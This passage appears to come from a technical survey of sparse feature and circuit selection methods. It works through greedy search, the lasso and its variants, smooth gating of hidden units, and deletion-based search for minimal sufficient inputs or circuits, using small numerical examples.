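Forward-backward search, or FoBa, both adds and deletes features. According to *Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors* (2019), it deletes a feature only if this raises the error by less than half of the reduction from the latest additions, which prevents it from repeating the same additions and deletions forever. In the running example, if the search can hold only two features, it never deletes anything. After it adds x3 and then x1, the deletion that raises the error least is removing x1, but this would undo the entire latest reduction. If the search can hold three features, it adds x2, then removes x3, which no longer reduces the error, and ends with the best pair. *Sparse Optimization on General Atomic Sets* (2019) proves the same worst-case guarantee for forward-backward search as for plain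 greedy search, and notes that no better guarantee is possible in general because the search may never delete a feature.

Ament and Gomes avoid this by always going one feature over the limit. Their method starts with the k top-ranked features, then alternates between adding the best feature outside the set and dropping the least useful one in it. From {x1, x3}, it adds x2 and drops x3.

Swap search tries replacing each feature in the set with each feature outside it, makes an exchange that lowers the loss, and repeats until no exchange helps. Hazimeh and Mazumder (2018), in *Fast Best Subset Selection*, speed this up by holding the other coefficients fixed while they test a swap. For squared error and features on the same scale, a swap then helps exactly when the new feature's best coefficient is larger in absolute value than the coefficient it replaces. The fit on {x1, x3} has coefficients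 of 0.4375 and 0.9375. With x3 removed and x1 held at 0.4375, the best coefficient for x2 is 1, which is larger than 0.9375, so the search replaces x3 with x2. Refitting then gives a perfect fit.

| Method | Approximate work for n examples and p features | Result at k = 1 (R²) | Result at k = 2 (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | np in total | x3 (0.72) | x3 and x1 (0.78) |
| Forward stepwise | np per feature added | x3 (0.72) | x3 and x1 (0.78) |
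| OMP | np per feature added, with a smaller constant | x3 (0.72) | x3 and x1 (0.78) |
| Backward elimination | np² for the first fit, then p − k deletions | x1 (0.50) | x1 and x2 (1.00) |
| Swap search | k(p − k) swaps to test per pass | x3 (0.72) | x1 and x2 (1.00) |

(Where x1 and x2 tie, the table shows x1.)

Testing every swap for a list of 35 neurons out of 348,160 takes about 12 million tests per pass. This is feasible because each test takes only a few operations once the program has stored the necessary products between features. Swaps mostly help when features are highly correlated. In Hazimeh and Mazumder's simulations with 1,000 features, they greatly improved recovery of the true set when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9, but made little difference at 0.5. *Scalable Subset Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2025) adds one-for-one swaps to its search because several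 competing sets can have nearly equal losses when features are highly correlated.

A set that no single swap can improve may still be far from the best. Suppose two neurons carry the same strong signal w, which has nothing to do with the target, and one of them also carries a faint trace of the target:

a = w

b = w + 0.1y

where w and y both have variance 1. Alone, a has an R² of 0 and b has about 0.01, yet 10(b − a) equals y exactly. Now add two ordinary features, c and d, that are uncorrelated with each other and with w and have an R² of 0.3 each. Ranking, forward stepwise and OMP all return {c, d}, with an R² of 0.6. Replacing either one with a or b brings R² down to about 0.3, so swap search stays where it is. Only exchanging both at once helps. Backward elimination gets this one right, because c and d have zero coefficients in the fit on all four.

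Hazimeh and Mazumder also allow swaps of several features at a time, and use a mixed-integer solver to find them. As the permitted number grows, there are fewer sets that no swap can improve. Eventually only the best sets remain, but by then the search is as hard as the original problem. Splicing, the technique used in the software library *abess* (2021), also exchanges features. For linear regression, it finds the best subset in polynomial time with high probability. *Best-Subset Selection in Generalized Linear Models* (2023) extends the approach to logistic regression, with a guarantee that the result is likely to include the right features. Both guarantees assume well-behaved data and allow a small chance of failure, so they are consistent with the problem being NP-hard.

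### When greedy search picks the right features

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gives the classic condition under which OMP makes no mistakes. It applies when the target is an exact combination of k features. Take each feature outside that set, fit it by least squares on the k features inside, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the sum is below 1 for every outside feature, OMP finds the right set in k steps. Tropp calls this the exact recovery condition. (It also guarantees success for a noiseless relative of the lasso.)

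The running example violates it. The fit of x3 on x1 and x2 has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which sum to 1.2.

The proof starts from the fact that, as long as every choice so far has been right, the residual is a combination of the right features. Only the part of an outside feature that the right features reproduce can then correlate with the residual, so the outside feature's score is a sum of their scores, weighted by the fitted coefficients. For x3 at the first step, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which is higher than the score of 1 for x1 or x2. If the weights had summed to less than 1, x3 could not have scored higher than the better of the two.

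OMP can still find the right features when the condition is violated. Tropp's converse, which assumes that no target has two different exact representations with k features, shows only that OMP fails on some combinations of the right features. For the target x1 + cx2, with c between 0 and 1, x1 scores 1 and x3 scores 0.6(1 + c), so x3 scores higher only if c is above 2/3. At c = 0.5, OMP picks x1, then x2, and gets the right pair. If c is negative, x3 never has the highest score. OMP therefore picks x3 first only when x1 and x2 contribute to the target in the same direction and by similar amounts. It cannot recover from that mistake, because no set of k features that includes the wrong one can fit the target exactly. Forward stepwise makes the same first choice when the features are on the same scale, so it fails on the same targets.

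An analyst can't check the condition directly without knowing the right set. Tropp therefore gives a cruder version that uses only μ, the largest absolute correlation between any two features. OMP is safe for every exact target with k features if

k < ½(1/μ + 1)

This test is very demanding. For k = 8, every pair of features in the pool must have a correlation below 0.067. If any pair has a correlation of 0.7, a level most of Cavus and colleagues' neurons exceed, the test covers only k = 1. Tropp also has a version that adds up correlations instead of using the largest, which is much less strict for pools where each feature resembles only a few others. For example, if features are arranged in a line, with a correlation of 0.2 between neighbours, 0.04 at two steps apart and so on, the first test covers sets of up to two features and the summed version covers sets of any size. Tropp proves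 only that a condition of this kind is sufficient, although Ament and Gomes call it necessary for the forward methods.

Real targets are rarely exact combinations of a few features. Tropp proves that, for any target, OMP's error (the length of the residual) is at most √(1 + 6k) times the best possible if no feature's absolute correlations with any k others sum to more than 1/3. This factor is 7 at k = 8, and Tropp advises treating the result as qualitative. Zhang (2010), in *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP*, shows that OMP can also estimate the coefficients stably from noisy data. His condition, the restricted isometry property, requires roughly that every small group of features be close to uncorrelated.

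*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a program chooses a few facts about each case to show to the person deciding it, and the choice can differ between cases. Greedy selection is optimal if the features are independent and binary and the person takes the facts at face value, without asking why the program chose them. Guo and Spiess have no such proof for correlated housing data, but greedily choosing up to ten facts per home still cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home.

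### How good a fit greedy search guarantees

Das and Kempe ask an easier question: how close does the greedy set's R² come to the best R², whether or not the features are the right ones? Their answer depends on how much features help one another. Take any part of the greedy set as given, and any group of up to k other features. Add up the gains in R² from adding each member of the group separately, and divide by the gain from adding the whole group at once. The submodularity ratio, γ, is the smallest value that this fraction can take. If it is at least 1, features never achieve more together than separately. Forward stepwise satisfies

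R² of the greedy set ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × best R²

At any step, adding all the missing members of the best set would close the gap between the current R² and the best R². There are at most k of them, so one of them must close at least γ/k of the gap by itself, and forward stepwise adds a feature that raises R² at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is no more than e^(−γ).

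Computing γ means checking very many groups, but Das and Kempe show that γ is never lower than the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is the lowest variance that any weighted combination of the standardised features can have when the squared weights sum to 1. It is near zero when some feature is almost a weighted combination of others. In the running example it is 1 − 0.6√2, or about 0.15, which guarantees forward stepwise at least 14% of the best R², compared with the 78% it actually achieves.

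Part of the difference comes from using the eigenvalue in place of γ. Here γ is lowest once x3 is in the set. Adding x1 or x2 alone then raises R² by 0.061, but adding both raises it by 0.28. The two separate gains sum to 0.1225, so γ is 0.1225/0.28, or 0.44, which guarantees 35%. The rest of the difference comes from the formula itself, which guarantees only 63% even with uncorrelated features, where γ is 1 and forward stepwise is exactly optimal.

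Comparing the guarantees for different methods on one dataset can even mislead. Das and Kempe also prove bounds for OMP and for ranking, and in the running example these come to about 6% and 62.5%, although all three methods return the same pair. A low guarantee is therefore poor evidence that a search went badly. On two real datasets (Boston house prices and World Bank development indicators), Das and Kempe found that γ was mostly below 0.4, which guarantees no more than about 33%, but exhaustive search showed that forward stepwise was optimal or nearly optimal on both. These problems were small, with at most 29 features and k no higher than 8. When Das and Kempe ignored groups of features that could add little to the R² already achieved, γ rose to 0.8 or more, so the groups that had lowered γ mostly didn't matter to the fit.

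They can matter, though. If c and d in the neuron example had an R² of 0.02 each instead of 0.3, forward stepwise would still choose them over a and b, and would finish with an R² of 0.04 when a and b together would give 1. In this case γ is at most 0.01, and the low guarantee correctly indicates that the result may be poor.

A search can also reach a good R² without finding the right features. Ament and Gomes tested forward and backward methods on synthetic data with 64 features, 32 of which made up the target. As the smallest singular value fell, the forward methods recovered the true set less often, and backward elimination did better. They also mention, without giving figures, further experiments in which the forward methods' R² declined much more slowly than their ability to recover the set.

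## Penalised methods: the lasso and its relatives

Greedy search settles on features one at a time. The lasso adjusts every coefficient at once and leaves many of them at exactly zero, so one optimisation gives both the support and the coefficients. Tibshirani (1996) introduced it in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* as a compromise between best subset selection, whose short lists can change a lot after a small change in the data, and ridge regression, which is steadier but keeps every feature. Instead of limiting the number of nonzero coefficients, the lasso penalises their total size:

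minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁ over β

Here ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the analyst chooses λ. Gao and colleagues used this penalty, with a classification loss, to find their hallucination neurons.

### Why a sum is easier than a count

A function is convex if its value at any point between two others is never above the straight line joining their values. The number of nonzero coefficients is not convex. The coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one nonzero entry each, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has two. The sum of absolute values is convex, and it equals 1 at all three points. The squared error is also convex, so the whole lasso problem is convex and any local minimum is a global one. Hastie and colleagues solved the lasso for 100 values of λ in less than 0.01 seconds on the problem size where forward stepwise took 0.8 seconds.

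When the features are uncorrelated and have length one, the lasso has a simple formula. If b_j is the ordinary least-squares coefficient of feature j, then

β_j = sign(b_j) × max(|b_j| − λ, 0)

Suppose the least-squares coefficients are 3, 1 and 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the lasso gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Best subset selection at k = 2 gives 3, 1 and 0, selecting the same features without shrinking their coefficients. Ridge regression divides all three coefficients by the same number, so none becomes zero.

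The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero because of the slope of its absolute-value penalty. Moving a coefficient away from zero raises the penalty at a rate of λ, however small the move, so the coefficient stays at zero unless the move lowers the squared error faster than that. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so it doesn't keep coefficients there. The absolute-value penalty has the same slope at large coefficients, so it also shrinks the coefficients of the features it selects.

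Shrinkage is useful when the data are noisy. Best subset selection picks whichever features happen to fit best and fits them without shrinking their coefficients, so when it searches many features, it follows the noise more closely than a fit on k features chosen in advance. According to Hastie and colleagues, the lasso's shrinkage offsets this enough that its effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely a fit follows the data, equal the expected number of features selected.

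### The path of solutions

At a large enough λ, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, features enter. Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, give the conditions that hold at every solution, where r is the residual:

- if feature j is selected, x_jᵀr equals λ times the sign of its coefficient;
- if it is not, |x_jᵀr| is at most λ.

So all the selected features are tied in how strongly they go with the residual, and no other feature exceeds them. Between changes in the support, the coefficients move in straight lines as λ falls, so an algorithm only has to find the points where the lines bend:

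1. Start at the largest value of |x_jᵀy|, where the first feature is about to enter.
2. Work out how the coefficients of the tied features must move to stay tied as λ falls.
3. Find the next λ at which another feature joins the tie or a selected feature's coefficient reaches zero, and add or remove that feature.
4. Repeat until λ reaches zero.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) likens this algorithm to OMP, except that it always reaches the exact solution. This is the solution to the penalised problem, and its support can differ from the best subset. Unlike OMP, the algorithm can also drop features.

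Mairal and Yu proved that the lasso path can have as many as (3^p + 1)/2 straight segments for p features, or about 1.7 billion for 20 features. Their examples are artificial, and in practice the number usually grows in proportion to the size of the problem. They also showed how to follow an approximate path with far fewer segments, to a chosen accuracy.

For the running example, take one half of the expected squared error as the loss, so that covariances replace the products x_jᵀr. The covariances with y are 1 for x1 and x2 and 1.2 for x3, so x3 enters first, at λ = 1.2. Its coefficient is then 1.2 − λ, which leaves x1 and x2 with a covariance of 1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ), or 0.28 + 0.6λ, with the residual. This equals λ at λ = 0.7, where both features join. From there down to zero,

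β1 = β2 = 1 − 1.43λ

β3 = 0.71λ

| λ | x1 and x2 | x3 | Lasso's support | Two largest coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | {x3} | only x3 is nonzero |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | {x3} | only x3 is nonzero |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.43 | {x1, x2, x3} | x3 and either x1 or x2 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | {x1, x2, x3} | x1 and x2 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 | {x1, x2, x3} | x1 and x2 |
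| 0 | 1 | 0 | {x1, x2} | x1 and x2 |

No positive λ gives the support {x1, x2}. The coefficient of x3 disappears only when the penalty does.

This happens because, starting from a fit that uses only x1 and x2, replacing a little of both with x3 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the loss. A coefficient of s on x3 replaces 0.6s on each of the others, so the total size of the coefficients falls by 1.2s − s = 0.2s and the penalty falls by 0.2λs. The noise in x3 adds 0.14s² to the loss. The sum of loss and penalty is lowest at s = 0.2λ/0.28 = 0.71λ, which is exactly the coefficient on the path.

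An easy fix is to keep only the k largest coefficients. When λ is below about 0.47, the two largest belong to x1 and x2, which are the correct features. The analyst still has to choose a small enough λ, because between 0.47 and 0.7 the top two include x3.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu worked out when this failure happens in general. Their irrepresentable condition resembles Tropp's condition for OMP, but it allows for noise in the target. It also fits each outside feature on the right ones, but it adds up the coefficients with the signs that the right features have in the target, not their absolute values. The total must be below 1 in absolute value for every outside feature. In symbols,

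|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the right features, C₂₁ holds those between the outside features and the right ones, and β₁ holds the right features' coefficients. For a fixed set of features and a growing amount of data, the condition is almost exactly what the lasso needs to find the right set. If some total is above 1, even unlimited data and a perfectly chosen λ don't make success certain.

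In the running example, x1 and x2 both have positive signs in the target, so the total for x3 is 1.2, as it was in Tropp's condition. This rules out the right support. A lasso fit on x1 and x2 alone has coefficients of 1 − λ, so the residual is λ(x1 + x2). The covariance of x3 with that residual is 1.2λ, which exceeds the limit of λ for a feature outside the support.

The lasso can fail on a target that OMP gets right. With the target x1 + 0.5x2, the lasso also starts with x1, but x3 enters next, at λ = 0.75, and never leaves. The total depends only on the signs of the coefficients, which haven't changed, so it is still 1.2. With x1 − 0.5x2, the two terms in the total cancel, and the lasso returns the right pair for every λ below 0.5.

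Zhao and Yu also tested how sharp the boundary is. They generated 100 datasets with 32 features, 5 of them right, and redrew a small amount of noise 1,000 times for each. When the total was below 0.8, almost every run had some λ that gave the right support. When the total was above 1.3, hardly any run did. The condition holds much less often when there are more right features. Among random correlation matrices for 32 features, it held 83% of the time with 4 right features and 22% with 8. With 256 features, 64 of them right, it held in none of 1,000 draws. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the matrices have stronger correlations than some real data.

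Simulations often use an easier design, in which the features are arranged in a line and their correlations fall from ρ to ρ² and so on with distance. The condition then holds for any number of right features, which makes the lasso look better than it is. But the margin can be tiny. At ρ = 0.9, a feature between two right ones with the same sign has a total of 1.8/1.81, or 0.994, so the lasso may need a huge amount of data to exclude it.

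The features the lasso selects also depend on their units. If the analyst halved every value of x3, its coefficient would have to double to have the same effect on the prediction, which would double its penalty. The total would drop to 0.6, and the lasso would return {x1, x2} for every λ below 1. Best subset selection and forward stepwise give the same support whatever the units. Analysts usually put all features on the same scale before running the lasso, but for neurons, whose activations can differ greatly in size, this rescaling can change which ones are selected.

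### Undoing the shrinkage

The relaxed lasso takes the support from the lasso and refits it. In the simplified version that Hastie and colleagues use, the final coefficients are a weighted average:

β_relaxed = w β_lasso + (1 − w) β_LS

where β_LS is the ordinary least-squares fit on the lasso's support and w is between 0 and 1. In the running example at λ = 1, the lasso selects x3 but gives it a coefficient of only 0.2, for an R² of 0.22. A full refit (w = 0) raises the coefficient to 1.2 and R² to 0.72, and w = 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.7.

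This improves the fit, but it can't add a feature that the lasso left out or reliably remove one that the lasso selected. When λ is below 0.7, the full refit gives x3 a coefficient of exactly zero, but only because this target has no noise. With noise, the coefficient would be small but almost never exactly zero, so x3 would stay on the list.

Another option is to run the lasso first and then search among the features it keeps. Zhao and Yu report that this method, which Osborne and colleagues suggested in 1998, selected the right features in their simulations. It also works in the running example at any λ below 0.7. The method relies on the lasso including all the right features, along with some wrong ones, which it tends to do with plenty of data and a light penalty. With little data, the first pass may discard a right feature, as any filter can.

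### Adding a ridge term

The elastic net combines the lasso's penalty with a ridge penalty:

minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁ + λ₂‖β‖²

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net for genetic data, where features far outnumber examples and many are near-copies of each other (*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, 2005). The lasso can select at most as many features as there are examples, and it tends to keep just one feature from a group of near-copies. The ridge term removes this limit and spreads the coefficients over the group. Identical features receive equal coefficients. If two features are on the same scale, have correlation ρ and receive coefficients of the same sign, those coefficients differ by at most ‖y‖₁√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

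The elastic net's two penalties shrink the coefficients twice, so Zou and Hastie multiply them by 1 + λ₂, which leaves the support unchanged. As λ₂ grows without limit, the rescaled method stops depending on the correlations between features and keeps each feature whose correlation with the target passes a threshold. Increasing λ₂ therefore moves the elastic net from the lasso towards ranking features by their individual correlations with the target.

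The elastic net suits an analyst who wants to see every member of a group, but not one who wants the shortest list of features. In the running example it makes the problem worse, because the ridge term also favours keeping x3. No combination of the two penalties returns {x1, x2}.

### Penalties that level off

SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) and MCP (the minimax concave penalty) keep the lasso's slope at zero, which produces sparsity, but remove it for large coefficients, where it only causes shrinkage. Fan and Li developed SCAD, and Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, proposed MCP. (This is Cun-Hui Zhang, not the Zhang who studied OMP.) For a coefficient of absolute size b, the MCP penalty is

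λb − b²/(2γ) if b is at most γλ

γλ²/2 if b is larger

The slope of the MCP penalty starts at λ and falls steadily to zero at b = γλ, where b is the coefficient's absolute value. SCAD's slope stays at λ until b reaches λ, then falls to zero at γλ. When γ is very large, MCP is practically the lasso. As γ approaches zero, MCP behaves like a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients.

In the running example with γ = 7, the MCP problem is still convex because the curvature of the squared error outweighs the downward curvature of the penalty. For any λ below 1/7, its only minimum has coefficients of exactly 1, 1 and 0. The coefficients of x1 and x2 are on the flat part of the penalty, so the penalty does not shrink them, and no signal is left for x3 to explain.

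A smaller γ brings back the difficulty of the original problem. With γ = 2 and λ = 0.3, the fits on {x1, x2} and on {x3} are both local minima, with objectives of 0.18 and 0.37. An algorithm that only lowers the objective could stop at either. Zhang gets round this by following a path of solutions from zero and taking the first one reached at each λ. With γ = 2, this gives {x3} for λ between 0.28 and 1.2 and {x1, x2} for λ below 0.28. Exact search finds the same supports at k = 1 and k = 2.

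With more features than examples, no γ makes the whole problem convex. Zhang requires convexity only within small sets of features, and proves that MCP then finds the right set with high probability if the smallest true coefficient is well above the noise. The proof does not need the irrepresentable condition. MCP's advantage over the lasso can be large when many features matter. In a simulation with 200 features, 40 of them relevant, the lasso at its best λ selected exactly the right set in 1% of runs, SCAD in 45% and MCP in 83%. With only 10 relevant features, the rates were 88%, 92% and 98%.

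The adaptive lasso avoids the extra local minima by keeping the problem convex. It gives each feature its own λ, which is small if the feature had a large coefficient in an initial fit. But Zhang points out that this requires a good initial fit, which may be hard to get when features far outnumber examples.

### Smooth versions of the count

Other methods still count the selected features but replace each feature's on/off switch with something an optimiser can adjust gradually. Interpretability researchers have used this approach for problems where the analyst intervenes in the model rather than fitting a regression.

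An early example is *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, in which De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022) studied an LSTM, a type of language model that predates transformers. Given a sentence such as "The kid behind the tree avoids", they looked for a small set of the model's 1,300 hidden units that they could overwrite to make "avoid" more probable than "avoids". Each unit has a gate m and a replacement value b, and its new activation is (1 − m)h + mb, where h is the original activation. The optimiser learns the gates and replacement values together.

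A gate that is strictly 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so De Cao and colleagues made each gate random during training. The program draws a number from a smooth distribution over 0 to 1, stretches the range slightly past both ends, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A gate can therefore be exactly 0, with a probability that changes smoothly with the gate's parameter. The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities of being nonzero, so gradient descent can reduce it. After training, gates with an expected value above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

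De Cao and colleagues reversed the model's choice of verb form in 91.5% of cases by overwriting an average of 5.7 units, only at the subject of the sentence. For a similar task with "he" and "she", 5.3 units were enough in 93.9% of cases. When they instead ranked units with integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, and set the top 26 to zero, the verb form changed in only 31.5% of cases. This comparison is biased towards the gates, because they learned replacement values for their own method but not for the ranking.

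The gates find a set of units without proving that it is the smallest possible. There are about 118 billion sets of four units, and De Cao and colleagues judged exact search infeasible. Repeated runs give some idea of how uncertain the result is. In ten runs on the verb task, four units appeared every time and five others appeared in one to eight runs each. When De Cao and colleagues overwrote the units at every word instead of only at the subject, two units were enough. One of them, unit 776, had appeared in only two of the ten earlier runs, so the choice of intervention mattered at least as much as the randomness of the search.

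Mathur, Liquet and colleagues (2026) describe COMBSS-GLM, a method for prediction problems, in *Parsimonious Subset Selection for Generalized Linear Models with Biomedical Applications*. It extends an earlier method for linear regression to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. The method multiplies each feature's coefficient β_j by a weight t_j between 0 and 1, and the weights must sum to k. It adds a penalty, δ(1 − t_j²)β_j², for each feature whose weight is below 1.

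When δ is zero, the weights make no difference, because a larger coefficient can cancel out a smaller weight. When δ is large enough, the objective is concave in the weights, so its lowest value occurs where k weights are 1 and the rest are 0. The algorithm starts with equal weights and a small δ. At each step it fits one ridge-penalised model, finds the k features whose weights would lower the objective fastest if increased, moves the weights slightly towards selecting only those features, and raises δ. In the running example at k = 2, the first step already moves towards {x1, x2}, because a light ridge penalty barely changes the full fit's coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. The algorithm may still miss the best subset, because a concave function can have many local minima.

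The most striking result is on a dataset of four types of childhood tumour, with 2,308 gene measurements per sample, 63 training samples and 20 test samples. COMBSS-GLM classified all 20 test samples correctly using 12 genes. A version of the lasso that selects the same genes for every tumour type needed 35 genes to do the same. At the penalties chosen by cross-validation, this lasso selected 28 or 30 genes and classified 19 test samples correctly. COMBSS-GLM also classified 19 correctly with 8 genes.

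The reduction in the number of genes is impressive, but the accuracies are less informative than they look. The difference between 95% and 100% is one test sample. Mathur and colleagues identified both the 12-gene and the 35-gene models by their accuracy on the test samples, so neither perfect score is a reliable estimate of accuracy on new patients. They also refitted the genes that COMBSS-GLM selected but don't report doing so for the lasso, so shrinkage may explain part of the difference between the methods. Earlier researchers had classified the same test samples perfectly with 43 and 96 genes, so perfect accuracy here doesn't identify a unique set of genes.

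A second application used 158,210 genetic markers from 1,155 rice plants to predict whether the grains were longer than 6 mm. The method finished within minutes on ordinary hardware. At every k from 1 to 20, it selected a marker in GS3, a gene already known to affect grain length. Its other choices varied more with k. For example, markers on chromosome 12 appeared only at k = 8, 9 and 10.

In simulations with up to 1,000 features, COMBSS-GLM was better at recovering the right features than the lasso, SCAD and MCP, although Mathur and colleagues tuned every method on 10,000 extra examples that a real analyst wouldn't have. They leave a systematic comparison with exact solvers to future work, so it's unclear how often COMBSS-GLM finds the best subset. The comparison looks feasible for yes-or-no targets, since Liu and Lodi have solved logistic problems with nearly 90,000 features to proven optimality.

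## Search by removal: the smallest part that preserves the output

The usual way to find a small set of inputs or components that preserves a model's output is to start with all of them and remove parts as long as the output is preserved. This is much like backward elimination, but it uses a pass-or-fail test instead of squared error and does no refitting.

### Inputs that settle the output

Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant when 4a + 3b + c is at least 4, where a, b and c are yes-or-no facts scored 1 or 0. One applicant scores 1 on all three. Keeping a at 1 guarantees approval whatever values b and c take, so {a} is a sufficient reason for the decision. In general, for a model N and an input v, a set E of features is a sufficient reason if

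N(x) = N(v) for every input x that agrees with v on E

The set {b, c} is also a sufficient reason, since 3 + 1 = 4. Neither b nor c is enough alone, so neither can be removed, yet the set is twice as large as {a}. Deletion can end at either set. If it removes a first, it then has to keep both b and c. If it removes c first, it then removes b and ends with {a}.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for any linear classifier. The method ranks the features by how far changing each one could push the score towards the other decision, then keeps features from the top until the rest can't change the decision. Here the ranking is a, b, c, and keeping a alone is enough. This works because the effects of the changes add up, so a feature's importance doesn't depend on which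 others are in the set.

Changes to several inputs of a neural network can have a joint effect, so checking even one set of features means ruling out every combination of values for the others that would change the classification. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) translated small networks into mixed-integer programs, with a binary variable for whether each neuron is active. They then used a solver to look for an input that matched the original on the kept features but was classified differently. If none existed, the kept features guaranteed the classification, and they called such a set an abductive explanation.

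They applied deletion to networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3. Deletion took about 53 seconds per image and kept an average of 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500, which is long for an explanation. So many pixels are probably needed because the guarantee covers every way of filling in the others, including ways that produce images nobody would draw. The order of deletion also affected which pixels were kept. When the search went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave different but equally valid explanations of the same image.

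### Four grades of minimality

Both {a} and {b, c} are minimal in some sense. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality for circuits, which apply to any pass-or-fail test. They illustrate them with the exclusive-or network from the introduction to the preservation problem. It has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the exclusive-or of all six nodes. It always equals x2 because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. A removed node contributes 0, and a circuit passes if its output equals x2 for all four possible inputs.

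| Grade | Requirement for a passing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part makes it fail | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it fail | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more parts makes it fail | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer parts | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing either v2 or v3 alone leaves the other uncancelled. But removing both leaves {v1}, which passes, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit {v2, v4} outputs x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and neither node gives x2 alone. So {v2, v4} is subset-minimal, though it is twice the smallest size.

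Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} to illustrate quasi-minimality, the weakest grade, but this set is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it. The whole network is a better example because it is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal. Removing v1 breaks it, but removing v6 has no effect.

Sixteen of the network's 64 possible circuits pass. Eight of these are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no nodes, so two analysts could each report a circuit from which nothing can be removed and still disagree about every component.

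### How many tests deletion needs

The basic search goes through the parts once, in a fixed order, and removes each one if the rest still passes the test. For n parts this takes n tests. The search can keep a part that becomes removable only after later removals. Suppose each part adds a fixed amount to the output, and a circuit passes if its output differs from the original by at most 1. Part a adds 2 and part b subtracts 1. The search tries a first and keeps it, because removing it would change the output by 2. It then removes b, which changes the output by 1. Removing a as well would now leave the output only 1 away from the original, because the two changes partly cancel, but the search doesn't go back to a.

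An exhaustive variant repeats the pass until no more parts can be removed. The result is always locally minimal, but in the worst case each pass removes only one part, so the search needs n + (n − 1) + … + 1 tests.

Binary search needs far fewer tests. It puts the parts in order and tests the circuit that remains after removing the first half of them. If that circuit passes, it tries removing more, and if it fails, it tries removing fewer, halving the range each time. It stops when it finds a number m such that the circuit passes with the first m parts removed but fails with one more removed. That additional part is a breaking point, so the circuit is quasi-minimal, but many of the other remaining parts may be unnecessary.

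| Search | Tests for n parts | Tests for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges | Guarantee with any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | log₂ n, rounded up | 15 | quasi-minimal |
| One pass | n | 32,491 | goes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 528 million | locally minimal |

A search method with a better guarantee can return a larger circuit. In the exclusive-or network, both kinds of one-at-a-time deletion can remove only v6, whatever the order, so both end with five nodes. Binary search working backwards from v6 first removes v6, v5 and v4 together, and this passes the test. Removing v3 as well fails, so it returns {v1, v2, v3} after two tests. If it started from v1, it would remove nothing.

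Ordinary networks can have the same problem as exclusive-or. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with three hidden nodes whose output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Deletion keeps all three nodes because removing any one changes the output for positive x, even though removing the two ReLU nodes together would leave the output unchanged. With m such cancelling pairs, deletion keeps 2m + 1 hidden nodes when one would be enough, so there is no limit to how much larger its circuit can be than the smallest one.

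### When adding parts never hurts

Deletion on inputs doesn't have this problem. Fixing one more input only reduces the number of ways to fill in the rest, so it can't turn a pass into a fail. A test like this, where adding parts to a passing set never makes it fail, is called monotone.

With a monotone test, a single pass in any order ends with a subset-minimal set. Suppose the search returned a set C, but a smaller set C′ inside it also passes. Take a part that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to remove that part, the remaining set still contained all of C′, so it passed by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed the part, which contradicts its being in C.

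The result may still not be the smallest set. The lender's model has a monotone test, and deletion can still return {b, c}.

Most tests on circuits are not monotone, but Hadad and colleagues show how to construct one that is. The circuit runs on any input from a range Z, while the components outside it take the values they would have in the full network on any input from another range, Z′. The circuit passes if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every such combination. They prove that this test is monotone if Z′ includes Z and the possible activations are closed under mixing, which means that any combination of component values taken from different inputs in Z′ also arises from a single input in Z′. When a part joins the circuit, it computes its own value instead of taking a replacement. Under these conditions, the test already covered that value as a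 replacement, so adding the part cannot make a passing circuit fail.

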